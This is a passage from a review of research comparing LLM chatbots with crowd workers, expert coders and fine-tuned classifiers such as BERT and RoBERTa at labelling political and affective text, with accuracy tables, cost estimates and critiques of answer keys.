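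When chatbots supply the reference labels, the bias favors chatbots instead. Low-cost models reach up to 99% accuracy on ContentBench, Haman's test set of model-written posts. A person who disagreed with the three models that labeled it would be marked wrong, unless Haman had caught the models' mistake when checking by hand.

A fair comparison of chatbots with human coders needs an answer key from a third source, such as specialists or a public record. If specialists write the key, a researcher can rank crowd workers against chatbots but can't show that either did better than the specialists.

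### ChatGPT and MTurk workers on content moderation

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, using 6,183 texts. Most were about content moderation, meaning social media companies' decisions to remove or flag posts. These included 2,382 tweets and 1,606 news articles from 2020 and 2021, and 339 tweets from January 2023. The other 1,856 texts were tweets by members of the US Congress.

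Annotators judged whether a text was relevant to the subject, which of six topics it covered, and whether it favoured repealing Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. They also judged whether the text presented moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of 14 policy frames, or aspects of an issue, it emphasised. Some tasks applied to only some texts.

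Trained political science students supplied the reference labels, with two students reading each text. Two MTurk workers then labelled each text using the same codebook. The workers were all in the United States, had approval rates above 90% and held Amazon's "Master" status. GPT-3.5 also received the codebook, without examples or any wording added for the model.

GPT-3.5's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of MTurk workers on average, and each label cost less than $0.003, roughly a thirtieth of the MTurk price. Its accuracy on relevance, which has only two possible labels, was 83% for the Congress tweets, 70% for the older content moderation tweets and 59% for the 2023 ones, where it often mislabelled tweets about the suspension of particular users. Part of its lead came from the workers' unreliable labelling, as two workers gave the same label to only 56% of texts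 on average, compared with 79% for two students.

Gilardi and colleagues computed accuracy only on texts to which both students had given the same label. The students agreed on 79% of texts on average, so this left out about a fifth. As with other test sets that exclude disputed texts, this probably raised the scores of both GPT-3.5 and the crowd workers. The effect on the gap between them is less clear. If they did equally well on the omitted texts, GPT-3.5's lead across all the texts would be about 20 points instead of 25. To erase that lead, the workers would have had to beat GPT-3.5 by more than 90 points on the omitted texts, which is implausible.

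GPT-3.5's lead over the workers may have been larger on the omitted texts, since across tasks it tended to be larger where the students agreed less (a correlation of −0.37). But a pattern across tasks may not hold for the difficult texts within a task, and the study gives no accuracy figures for those texts.

The comparison excludes labels for stance, topic and policy frame in the news articles. Gilardi and colleagues explain in the appendix that they tried to have people assign these labels but failed, because the articles dealt mainly with platforms' policies and actions and with criticism of them. The average lead therefore covers only tasks that trained readers could do.

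Later work also tested models that researchers can run on their own computers. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes a comparison on tweets and news articles in which such models also beat MTurk workers, while ChatGPT did best. Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024), in *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, enlarged the collection to 9,777 texts but kept the codebook and the rules for recruiting workers. These results therefore add much less evidence about other groups of crowd workers than about other models.

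Chatbots' lead over crowd workers can also be much smaller. The survey summarises a test by He and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for some labelled examples and then used them to label new texts. It beat crowd workers on one yes-or-no task and matched them on two others.

### University students as the opponents

Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, compared LLMs with human coders who knew the subject better than anonymous crowd workers would. The coders were 146 students at Esade, a university in Barcelona, and most were Spanish citizens. The texts were 210 Spanish news articles, averaging about 500 words, that mentioned a 2012 programme to pay off local governments' overdue bills.

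Most students read three articles each. For every article, they listed the municipalities it named, counted them, and decided whether anyone criticised the municipal government. If someone did, they chose the critic and the target from lists. Those choices often depend on knowledge from outside the text. For example, an article may name only a councillor, so the reader has to work out whether the councillor's party runs the town or is in opposition.

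To make the answer key, one of the researchers labelled all 210 articles, and a colleague or research assistant then labelled each one again. The two sets of labels matched on whether there was criticism in 91% of articles. Among the articles with criticism, they matched 73% of the time on its source and equally often on its target. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and kept the disputed articles in the test, whereas Gilardi's team had left such texts out.

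All four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored higher than the students on all five tasks, although GPT-3.5's small lead in identifying the critic could be due to chance. The more advanced models generally did better on the difficult articles, which the researchers had disagreed about, than the students did on the easier ones.

Bermejo and colleagues also compared the models with the better-scoring half of the students. These students roughly matched GPT-3.5 and sometimes beat it, but scored below the other three models. The comparison favors the students, because selecting them by their scores on the same test also selects for good luck and easy articles.

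The students had little reason to be careful, because their course credit depended on finishing and passing two attention checks, not on accuracy. They also had no training or practice with the researchers' rules. Half of them finished all three articles in under 18 minutes, and two students who read the same article agreed on whether it contained criticism only 58% of the time. The study therefore shows that chatbots can outperform educated readers doing a short assignment, which is how many researchers get their labels, but it does not show that chatbots outperform trained coders.

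The models were much cheaper and faster than the students. Labelling every article twice cost $0.20 with GPT-3.5 and $8.53 with Claude 3 Opus, the most expensive of the four models. The labelling took minutes, whereas collecting the students' answers took about 98 days.

Crowd workers can also outperform chatbots. *The Efficacy of Large Language Models and Crowd Annotation for Accurate Content Analysis of Political Social Media Messages* (Stromer-Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd workers with several OpenAI models at labeling five kinds of political communication in posts by political candidates. Trained students supplied the answer key. The crowd generally had higher F1 scores than the free web version of ChatGPT and an earlier GPT model, while GPT-4 performed well against both the crowd and the key. An older chatbot that outperforms one crowd may therefore not outperform another.

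### Guessing a politician's party from one message

The task in Törnberg (2024), *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, was to guess a politician's party from a single Twitter message, so it needed no human-made reference labels. The messages came from members of parliament or Congress in 11 countries, in the two months before an election. Each country's two largest parties contributed equal numbers of messages, usually 250 each. Törnberg removed replies, retweets, messages with links and messages under 100 characters.

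Törnberg gave GPT-4 the country, the dates and the names of the two parties, and instructed it to make its best guess. For the US messages, Törnberg also recruited ten MTurk workers per message and three researchers with doctorates in political science or a related field. The comparison also included two classifiers trained on 5,000 other messages from each party. One was a fine-tuned BERT model, and the other was Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. The table gives the US results.

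| Annotator | Accuracy | Wrong out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.934 | 33 |
| Experts, majority of three | 0.860 | 70 |
| Crowd workers, majority of ten | 0.854 | 73 |
| Average expert | 0.830 | 85 |
| BERT | 0.808 | 96 |
| Average crowd worker | 0.804 | 98 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.792 | 104 |

GPT-4 was also more accurate than both classifiers in the other ten countries, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Its accuracy was lower outside the United States, and all the methods did worst in Sweden, where politicians on Twitter tend to write about personal matters. People labelled only the US messages, although Törnberg writes in the abstract that GPT-4 outperformed human coders across all the countries.

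Törnberg then read every message that each method got wrong. Both classifiers failed on one that accused Mike Pence and Donald Trump of holding "superspreader" events in Wisconsin during the pandemic. Its words had no strong link to either party, but a human reader can easily tell that a Republican probably didn't write it. GPT-4 got all such messages right. Whenever the human coders agreed on the correct party, GPT-4 also chose it.

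One message praised "a friend, a neighbor, a mom" who might soon serve on the country's highest court, but named nobody. GPT-4 correctly labeled it "Republican" and, when Törnberg asked for a reason, generated the explanation that the message was probably about Amy Coney Barrett, whom Trump had nominated to the Supreme Court that autumn. BERT and three of the ten crowd workers got it wrong. Törnberg cautions that an explanation generated afterwards may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

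From these cases, Törnberg concludes that GPT-4 can make inferences from context that people used to consider distinctly human. The accuracy figures are good evidence that it can combine a text with outside knowledge. They are weaker evidence that it can annotate stance or ideology, because party membership is a recorded fact, while careful readers can disagree about whether a tweet is hostile and have no record to check.

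Testing whether a model can guess the author's party can also reward associations that cause errors in labelling stance. In another message, a politician marked Down Syndrome Awareness Month and praised the role that people with the condition play in their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that the politician was a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican", and its explanation connected the subject to opposition to abortion. But the message didn't mention abortion, so by Burnham's definition it takes no stance on it, and using the same association to label its stance on abortion would give the wrong answer. The association would also spoil a study of whether Republicans post more about disability, because the model would be using the subject of a post to decide who was a Republican.

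GPT-4 may also have been trained on the US messages, which were public and dated from 2020, and so could have linked some of them to the people who wrote them. Törnberg found similar accuracy in a further test on randomly chosen users whose affiliations weren't public, so memorised names probably don't explain the whole lead.

Törnberg's second reason for using a recorded fact is that a classifier can learn coders' mistakes and get credit for repeating them when the same coders label both the training and test texts. For example, if the coders tend to miss sarcasm, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to take sarcastic praise at face value and be marked right, while a chatbot that recognizes the sarcasm will be marked wrong.

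This argument applies only to systematic mistakes, since a classifier can't learn random ones. It also assumes that the coders' choices are mistakes. When coders deliberately follow an unusual definition, as with "neutral" in the VAST stance dataset, a researcher may want an annotator that has learned it. In Törnberg's study, the training labels were the politicians' true parties, so the classifiers had no coders' errors to copy, and GPT-4 still beat BERT by nearly 13 points. This result fits the argument but doesn't test it. A test would require training and scoring the same classifier on human-made labels as well.

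### The quality of crowd labels

Crowd workers did far better in Törnberg's study than in Gilardi's, relative to the model they were compared with. The studies had different tasks and also used the workers differently. Both hired US-based MTurk Masters, but Törnberg also put four messages with an obvious answer into each batch of 50 and discarded all of a worker's labels if the worker missed one. Törnberg had ten answers per message and could take a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 80.4% for the average worker to 85.4%, higher than the average expert's 83.0%. Gilardi's team had two workers per text, so a majority vote couldn't settle disagreements.

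If ten workers were each right 80% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual figure was 85.4%, so the workers tended to get the same messages wrong, presumably because those messages held few clues or misleading ones. Hiring more workers wouldn't have fixed many of those errors.

Non-experts may also do better when a text openly expresses what the researcher is looking for. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* gives the example of medical records. Someone without medical training can find the cause of a disease when the text states that it developed "because of" an infection, but finding it may take expertise when the link is only implied. This may help explain why some researchers find crowd labels as good as experts' and others don't.

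Crowds also change over time. Gilardi and colleagues cite concerns that the quality of MTurk data has fallen. They add that CrowdFlower, where Mohammad and colleagues had the 2016 stance tweets labelled, is no longer practical for academics now that a company focused on business customers has bought it. Good labels from a past crowd are therefore only a rough guide to what researchers would get today.

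Since 2023, workers may also have pasted their tasks into a chatbot. Törnberg collected the MTurk labels in early March of that year and notes that the practice was not yet widespread. A few months later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of the MTurk workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. The share may be lower for annotation, since choosing a label takes less effort than writing a summary.

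Even if only a modest share of crowd workers used chatbots to produce their labels, these comparisons would be less reliable. The measured gap between people and machines would shrink in studies that compare a chatbot with the workers. If the workers supplied the reference labels, the chatbot would score higher for agreeing with another chatbot. Attention checks offer little protection, because a chatbot can pass the kind that Törnberg used.

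### Experts as contestants and as the answer key

The evidence that chatbots can beat experts is much weaker than the evidence that they can beat crowd workers. Trained students or the researchers themselves wrote the answer keys in the Gilardi, Bermejo and Stromer-Galley studies, so a chatbot could not have outscored those students or researchers. In Törnberg's US test, a chatbot could outscore the experts, and it did. But expertise helped little on this task, since the experts' majority answer was right for only three more messages than the crowd's. The experts were also three political scientists guessing parties from general knowledge, rather than coders who had practised with a codebook.

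*Large Language Models as a Substitute for Human Experts in Annotating Political Text* (Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg, 2024) compared GPT-4's labels with those of expert coders on tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy. The labels covered whether a text was political, how negative it was, its sentiment and its ideology. GPT-4 matched the experts on up to 95% of tweets. It did worse on the longer news articles and very slightly worse on texts in languages other than English. Accuracy improved when an expert decided cases where repeated runs of GPT-4 gave different labels.

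A match of 95% is easier to judge if we know how often a second expert would have matched the first. Bermejo's team made a rough comparison of this kind. On the three tasks with identical instructions for everyone, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly the same answer as the final key at least 70% of the time, a common minimum for agreement between coders. The students matched the key less than 70% of the time. The researchers who wrote the key had agreed with each other somewhat more often than the models agreed with the key.

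Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, made the comparison in more detail, using 235 party manifestos in 21 languages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each summarised a manifesto's content on six issues, then scored all three models' summaries from 1 to 7. The researchers did this once without examples and once with three examples, and averaged the scores, up to 18 for each manifesto and issue.

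Their benchmark was surveys in which political scientists had placed the same parties on the same issues, typically with a dozen or more experts per party. To measure how well experts agree, they repeatedly split the panels from one survey in half at random and correlated the two halves' average scores. The table compares those correlations with the ones between the models and the experts. For the second run, they repeated the whole procedure three months later with updated models.

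| Issue | Expert half-panels with each other | Models with experts, first run | Models with experts, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public spending | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Social policy | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Immigration | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| European integration | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Environment | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Decentralisation | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Benoit and colleagues treat the correlation between half-panels as the highest they could reasonably expect from the models. This limit is too low, because they compared the models with full panels, whose averages are less noisy. A standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the half-panel correlation, estimates the correlation between two full panels at 0.94 for taxes and spending, 0.95 for social policy, 0.94 for immigration and 0.97 for European integration. On these four issues, the models agreed with the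 experts almost as closely as a second full panel would be expected to.

The low correlations for decentralisation may have more to do with the manifestos than with the models. Almost every party's manifesto favoured some decentralisation, whereas the experts, who could use everything they knew about a party, spread the parties across the whole scale. The models scored only the manifestos, so a low correlation with the experts' scores doesn't show that the models misread the text.

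The study also compares the models with human coders. The Manifesto Project, a decades-old research programme, has trained people to label manifestos sentence by sentence, and other researchers turn counts of those labels into party positions. The models' scores correlated better with the expert surveys than these positions did on all six issues. But the models also rated each party's position directly, while a count of sentences doesn't measure how strongly each is worded. Human coders who scored each manifesto from 1 to 7 might have done much better than the sentence counts.

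Benoit's team ran a final test on 23 agreements between parties forming coalition governments, for which no expert ratings existed. Most theories of coalition bargaining predict that the agreed policy on an issue will lie between the positions of the member parties. The models' estimates fitted this prediction 64% of the time, compared with 38% for estimates from hand-coded sentences, though on decentralisation the hand-coded estimates did better, by 61% to 43%. This test uses a theory as its answer key, and the researchers acknowledge that a real agreement could fall outside the predicted range, for instance if every member party had promised voters something that the government could not deliver.

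## Comparisons with classifiers trained on human labels

GPT-4 outperformed BERT at guessing politicians' parties in Törnberg's test, but the labels there were recorded facts, not human judgements. Trained classifiers have done better in most comparisons where people labelled both the training and test data. One reason, as with VAST's neutral texts, is that a classifier can learn from the training labels how the coders settle doubtful cases.

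### ChatGPT against RoBERTa, Word2Vec and a bag of words

In *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?*, Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023) asked ChatGPT to judge whether a speaker was high or low on each Big Five trait, whether a tweet was positive or negative, and whether the writer of a Reddit post had a "suicide tendency". ChatGPT had no API yet, so the researchers typed in every text by hand and kept the tests small, at 509 speakers, 359 tweets and 496 posts. They asked for a "guess" that didn't have to be correct, because ChatGPT often answered direct questions by saying it had too little information.

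The comparison used three classifiers trained on 6,000 speech transcripts, 1.4 million tweets and 138,000 posts. The first was a small network trained on the output of RoBERTa, whose weights stayed fixed. The second averaged the Word2Vec embeddings of a text's words, using a model trained on Google News articles. The third used a bag of words limited to the 10,000 most common words.

Each cell in the table shows accuracy followed by unweighted average recall, both in per cent. The last column shows what an annotator would score by always choosing the more common label.

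| Label | ChatGPT | RoBERTa | Word2Vec | Bag of words | Always the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 46.6 / 50.1 | 66.0 / 50.9 | 65.2 / 50.7 | 59.7 / 55.6 | 65.4 / 50 |
| Conscientiousness | 57.4 / 57.7 | 63.7 / 60.8 | 62.7 / 60.0 | 55.6 / 56.3 | 56.2 / 50 |
| Extraversion | 55.2 / 54.0 | 66.0 / 62.3 | 59.9 / 55.5 | 55.2 / 53.7 | 58.0 / 50 |
| Agreeableness | 44.8 / 48.4 | 67.4 / 51.9 | 67.2 / 51.0 | 58.5 / 55.7 | 66.8 / 50 |
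| Neuroticism | 47.2 / 49.1 | 62.1 / 61.2 | 56.8 / 54.6 | 56.0 / 55.8 | 53.8 / 50 |
| Sentiment | 85.5 / 85.5 | 85.0 / 85.0 | 79.4 / 79.4 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 50.7 / 50 |
| Suicide tendency | 92.7 / 91.2 | 97.4 / 97.4 | 92.1 / 91.2 | 92.7 / 90.9 | 66.7 / 50 |

RoBERTa's accuracy is 19 points higher than ChatGPT's on openness and 23 points higher on agreeableness. But about two-thirds of the speakers had "high" labels on these traits, so always guessing "high" would score within a point of RoBERTa. On openness, RoBERTa's accuracy and average recall are consistent only if it labelled 506 of the 509 speakers "high", while ChatGPT's scores imply that it labelled only about 39% of them "high". This accounts for the difference in accuracy. Neither could tell the open speakers from the others, with average recalls of 50.9% and 50.1%.

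RoBERTa clearly outperformed ChatGPT on extraversion and neuroticism, with average recall above 61%, while ChatGPT's was close to that of random guessing. On conscientiousness, the difference in average recall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

ChatGPT did best on sentiment, labeling 307 tweets correctly, two more than RoBERTa. RoBERTa had a clearer lead on suicide tendency, with 13 mistakes to ChatGPT's 36. The bag-of-words model also made 36 mistakes.

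These scores mean different things because the labels came from different sources. For personality, raters watched pairs of 15-second videos and judged which speaker seemed higher on a trait. A statistical model turned these judgments into trait scores, which Amin and colleagues split at the midpoint into high and low. The labels therefore record strangers' first impressions, formed partly from faces and voices, while ChatGPT and the classifiers had only a transcript.

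The suicide labels came from the forum where each post appeared. Posts in SuicideWatch and in a depression forum counted as suicidal, and posts in a forum for teenagers did not. Some of ChatGPT's 36 mistakes may be posts about depression that it reasonably labelled as not suicidal. RoBERTa could learn the differences between the forums from 138,000 examples.

The tweets came from the Sentiment140 collection. Its creators labelled the 1.6 million training tweets automatically, by whether the writer had used a happy or a sad emoticon, and the small test set by hand.

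### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thirteen problems

In *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, published later the same year, Amin, Mao and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to 13 problems. They could now use OpenAI's programming interface, so the tests were larger. For personality and emotion, they showed ChatGPT two texts and asked which expressed more of a trait or feeling, so random guessing would score 50%. They mainly compared ChatGPT with a recurrent neural network, which reads a text in sequence, trained on RoBERTa's output. The table gives accuracy on some of the problems.

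| Problem | Training texts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 100,000 | 80.5 | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| Suicide tendency | 23,398 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 98.4 |
| Big Five traits (range) | 5,992 | 48.9–55.5 | 49.7–57.4 | 58.1–61.6 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 18,709 | 59.1 | 66.7 | 90.7 |
| Which tweet got more retweets | 30,037 | 51.9 | 54.2 | 79.2 |
| Stress in tweets (smaller set) | 851 | 60.5 | 72.3 | 93.2 |
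| Stress in full Reddit posts | 1,511 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 89.9 |
| More joy | 823 | 74.1 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| More anger | 857 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 73.5 |

RoBERTa did best overall and GPT-4 came second. GPT-4's wins were mostly on tasks with about a thousand training texts, although RoBERTa won by 21 points on one set of stress tweets with even fewer. GPT-4's lead on the Reddit posts depends on the measure, since RoBERTa had the higher average recall (86.2% to 78.6%).

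Amin and colleagues attribute the chatbots' weakest results to "implicit signals", such as those for sarcasm and personality. The sarcasm results may also be due to the labelling, which counted every headline from the satirical site *The Onion* as sarcastic and every headline from *HuffPost* as sincere. A classifier trained on 18,709 of these headlines can learn the two publications' house styles, while the chatbots had the harder task of judging whether a headline was sarcastic.

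### Two labels for news tweets

For *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) had three trained student assistants label tweets from about 360 American news organisations, 1,000 for each of two yes-or-no tasks. The students judged whether a tweet had political content in one task, and whether it contained an "exemplar", communication researchers' term for a person journalists mention to illustrate a story, in the other. They agreed closely on both tasks, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.84, and an expert settled the remaining disagreements.

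DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, was the best annotator overall after being trained on the human labels. GPT-4 matched it on political content, but no chatbot came close to it on exemplars. GPT-4's recall on exemplars was 0.1 in the worst case. Since 43% of the tweets contained an exemplar, roughly 86 of the 200 test tweets would be expected to have one, and GPT-4 found about 9 of them.

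That result came from a prompt that named the two labels without defining them, so it partly measures whether GPT-4 could work out what "exemplar" meant. Adding the definition and labelled examples usually helped, though the effects were inconsistent. The students' agreement was almost the same for the two labels, so it could not have been used to predict the problem.

The codebook told coders to mark international news as non-political because the wider project was about American domestic politics. One non-political example is a tweet about a crowd celebrating a politician's election to the Israeli parliament. A definition-only prompt in the study's appendix omits this rule, so a chatbot given that prompt would have good reason to label such a tweet political, whereas DistilBERT could learn the rule from the coders' labels.

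### Tasks from across the social sciences

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) tested 13 language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's open FLAN models, on 20 classification tasks, with no examples in the prompts. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on most of the same tasks. Scores are F1 averaged over each task's labels.

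RoBERTa beat the best prompted model on 14 of the 19 tasks with scores for both. Its largest leads on short texts and conversations were 99.2 to 62.3 on types of figurative language, 71.6 to 35.9 on empathy in mental-health support conversations, and 62.5 to 32.3 on types of implicit hate. The comparison somewhat favours the prompted models, because the highest score among 13 models on a given test set will be partly due to luck.

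On three of the five tasks that RoBERTa lost, its training seems to have failed. On stance, it scored 36.1 to GPT-4's 76.0, and random guessing would score 33.3. Training can produce much better results on stance, since Ziems and colleagues cite a 2016 classifier that scored 67.8. In predicting whether a conversation would persuade someone, RoBERTa scored 33.3, the same as a classifier that gives every text one label when two labels are equally common. On features of Indian English, with 23 labels, it scored 3.0, slightly below chance.

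The researchers also read a sample of the errors. On figurative language, the chatbots often labelled similes as metaphors, even though similes usually contain "like" or "as". The researchers suggest that RoBERTa had learned to use those words. On emotion, where RoBERTa led by only 71.6 to 70.8, they read 50 tweets where no prompted model matched the reference label and judged that at least 18 of those labels were wrong.

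Putting three or five labelled examples in the prompt improved the FLAN models' results on some tasks and worsened them on others, so it wasn't a reliable substitute for training.

### How many labels a classifier needs

Most of these datasets were public, so the chatbots might have seen some of the labels. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) avoided this problem by using 11 password-protected or privately shared datasets from recent social science articles. They split the original coding into 27 yes-or-no tasks, gave GPT-4 the original instructions, and revised each prompt after reading GPT-4's mistakes on 250 texts.

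On 1,000 other texts per task, GPT-4's median accuracy was 0.85 and its median F1 was 0.71, but F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97 across tasks. On nine of the tasks, GPT-4 either missed more than half of the texts that should have received the label or was wrong more than half the time when it applied the label. F1 also varied widely between tasks within a dataset. On political speeches, it was 0.26 for one label and 0.81 for another.

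Whether GPT-4 or BERT did better depended on the number of training labels. When Pangakis and Wolken fine-tuned BERT on 250 labelled texts, GPT-4 outperformed it on 18 of 27 tasks. With 1,000 labelled texts, BERT outperformed GPT-4 on 10 of 14 tasks. Only 14 tasks had enough labels for the larger training set, so the two results aren't quite comparable. A companion study, *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024), used the same 14 tasks for both sizes. BERT's median F1 rose from 0.34 with 250 labels to 0.62 with 1,000, slightly above GPT-4's 0.59.

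Small training sets work especially poorly for rare labels. If a label applies to 5% of texts, a random sample of 250 contains only about 12 examples. GPT-4 doesn't have this problem because it can apply a written definition without labeled examples.

Researchers who use a chatbot still have to pay coders for human labels to check its output. Pangakis and Wolken estimate that a trained assistant would take 12.5 hours to label 1,000 tweets and would cost $187. That is a modest price for a better classifier in a large project, but a researcher who wants 30 different labels for a few thousand texts might reasonably decide not to train one.

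### Changed subjects and learned habits

Training on labelled texts helps only if the new texts resemble them. In *How to train your stochastic parrot*, Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025) compared sentiment classifiers on 945 tweets about US Supreme Court rulings. GPT-3, given a summary of the ruling and six labelled examples, correctly classified tweets as positive or negative 88.4% of the time. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for Twitter sentiment was correct 64.3% of the time, and a Naive Bayes classifier trained on 1.2 million Sentiment140 tweets was correct 57.7% of the time.

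Both classifiers had learned from labelled tweets on other subjects. One of the court tweets, which congratulates the justices on having "really celebrated PRIDE Month", reads as praise unless the reader knows that the court had just ruled for a baker who refused to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple. GPT-3's prompt explained the ruling. The study shows the risk of using a classifier trained on other subjects, but a classifier trained on several hundred of the court tweets might have done much better.

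Changing a definition takes more work with a trained classifier than with a chatbot. If researchers decide halfway through a project that international news should count as political, they must relabel the training texts and retrain the classifier. With a chatbot, they can edit a sentence of the prompt, though they still have to revise the labels they use to check its output.

The two sentiment tests by Amin's group come close to testing Törnberg's argument that classifiers get credit for repeating errors in their training labels. In both, the researchers trained RoBERTa-based classifiers on Sentiment140's emoticon labels. In the first, they tested on tweets that people had labelled by hand, and ChatGPT and RoBERTa tied. In the second, they used the emoticon-labelled tweets to get a larger test set, and RoBERTa led GPT-3.5 by eight points and GPT-4 by nearly five.

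In Sentiment140, an emoticon can make an otherwise neutral tweet "positive". The emoticons were removed from the training tweets, so an annotator has to guess from the remaining words which kind the writer used. A classifier trained on 100,000 examples can learn which everyday subjects tend to appear with smiling emoticons, but a prompt asking about sentiment gives a chatbot no reason to guess that way. The prompt and the network also changed between the two tests, so the whole shift can't be attributed to the labels.

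Smiles are a questionable stand-in for sentiment, so a higher score at predicting them is weak evidence that a classifier measures sentiment better.

### Comparisons with current models

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tests 19 newer language models on 18 of Ziems's tasks, using the same test texts and nearly the same prompts. RoBERTa's 2023 score is still higher than that of the best of these models on 9 of the 17 tasks for which RoBERTa has a score. The table gives the F1 scores, starting with RoBERTa's largest lead.

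| Task | RoBERTa, 2023 | Best prompted model, 2023 | Best prompted model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 71.6 | 35.9 | 31.4 |
| Emotion | 71.6 | 70.8 | 61.9 |
| Politeness | 75.8 | 59.7 | 67.8 |
| Figurative language | 99.2 | 62.3 | 92.5 |
| Humour | 73.1 | 61.3 | 69.3 |
| Implicit hate | 62.5 | 32.3 | 59.7 |
| Ideology of news articles | 85.1 | 51.5 | 82.6 |
| Power | 72.7 | 56.9 | 71.1 |
| Toxicity | 64.6 | 55.4 | 63.0 |
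| Ideology of short texts | 64.8 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| Misinformation | 81.6 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| Persuasion tactics | 52.0 | 56.4 | 72.4 |
| Discourse acts | 49.6 | 50.6 | 71.1 |
| Change in word meaning | 62.3 | 56.9 | 84.9 |
| Stance | 36.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 33.3 | 53.9 | 75.0 |
| Indian English features | 3.0 | 32.9 | 59.8 |

So the lead remains on about half the tasks, but it is much smaller. On implicit hate it shrank from 30 points to 3, and on the ideology of news articles from 34 to less than 3. Five of the nine remaining leads are under four points, and with no more than 500 texts per task, gaps that small could be due to chance.

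RoBERTa's lead on nine of the 17 tasks depends on how the comparison is set up. Using the best of 19 models for each task favors the chatbots, because a researcher has to pick one in advance. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest median score, trails RoBERTa on 10 of the 17. The chatbots' wins also include three tasks on which RoBERTa's training seems to have failed. Without those, RoBERTa leads on 9 of 14. But several of the chatbots' other wins are now very large, such as 22 points on discourse acts, the roles that comments play in an online discussion.

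Empathy is the clearest case where better chatbots haven't helped. None of the 19 models beat random guessing (33.3), while RoBERTa scored 71.6. Ziems and colleagues suspected that the experts' categories for empathy differ from the everyday meaning that language models learn. Newer models also score below a 2023 model on emotion, perhaps partly because some reference labels are wrong.

Two other studies from 2026 trained their own classifiers. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) covers competence and two components of warmth, trust and sociability. On the detailed scale, BERTweet, a BERT-style model made for tweets, had the best accuracy on sociability and competence, and no chatbot exceeded 50%. On a coarser scale, GPT-5.2 did best on sociability but comparatively poorly on competence. The newest models didn't reliably beat older ones, and adding examples to the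 prompt lowered the scores.

*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compares models at detecting anxiety in social media posts. The two trained classifiers scored lower than one chatbot and higher than another. Claude Sonnet 5, without examples, scored 0.846. MentalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to writing about mental health, scored 0.831 after fine-tuning, ordinary BERT scored 0.824, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806.

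The researchers also removed telltale keywords from the posts. The scores of BERT and MentalBERT each fell by about 0.13, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell by 0.086 to 0.720, which was higher than both. The trained classifiers had apparently depended more on those words. This would matter in studies of people who describe anxiety without naming it.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a generative language model on human labels. This takes more computing power than fine-tuning BERT, but methods such as LoRA reduce the amount needed by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. The literature review in *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026) reports that Alizadeh and colleagues narrowed the gap between open and proprietary models in this way.

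Fine-tuning can raise a model's score substantially. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* reports that, in earlier work on the same posts, Llama 3 8B scored 0.740 without fine-tuning and 0.860 with it, slightly above Claude Sonnet 5. But fine-tuned chatbots don't always beat BERT. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller open model fine-tuned with LoRA in the anxiety study, scored 0.812, below both BERT models. On the VAST stance texts, a fine-tuned model narrowly beat GPT-5.6. RoBERTa-large dates from 2019, so its 2023 scores may understate what training on the same labels could achieve today.

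### Classifiers trained on chatbot labels

A researcher can also have a chatbot label the training texts and then fine-tune a small classifier on those labels, a method called distillation. Its main advantage is lower cost. Pangakis and Wolken estimated that labeling 6.2 million tweets, the size of one published dataset, with GPT-4 would cost $8,990. Labeling 1,000 would cost less than $15, and a BERT model trained on those labels could then label the rest cheaply.

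Lower prices have since weakened this argument. Ibrahim and Zaki paid 5.5 cents per 1,000 texts for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. At that rate, labeling 6.2 million texts of similar length would cost about $340. Labeling them with Claude Fable 5.1 would still cost about $49,000.

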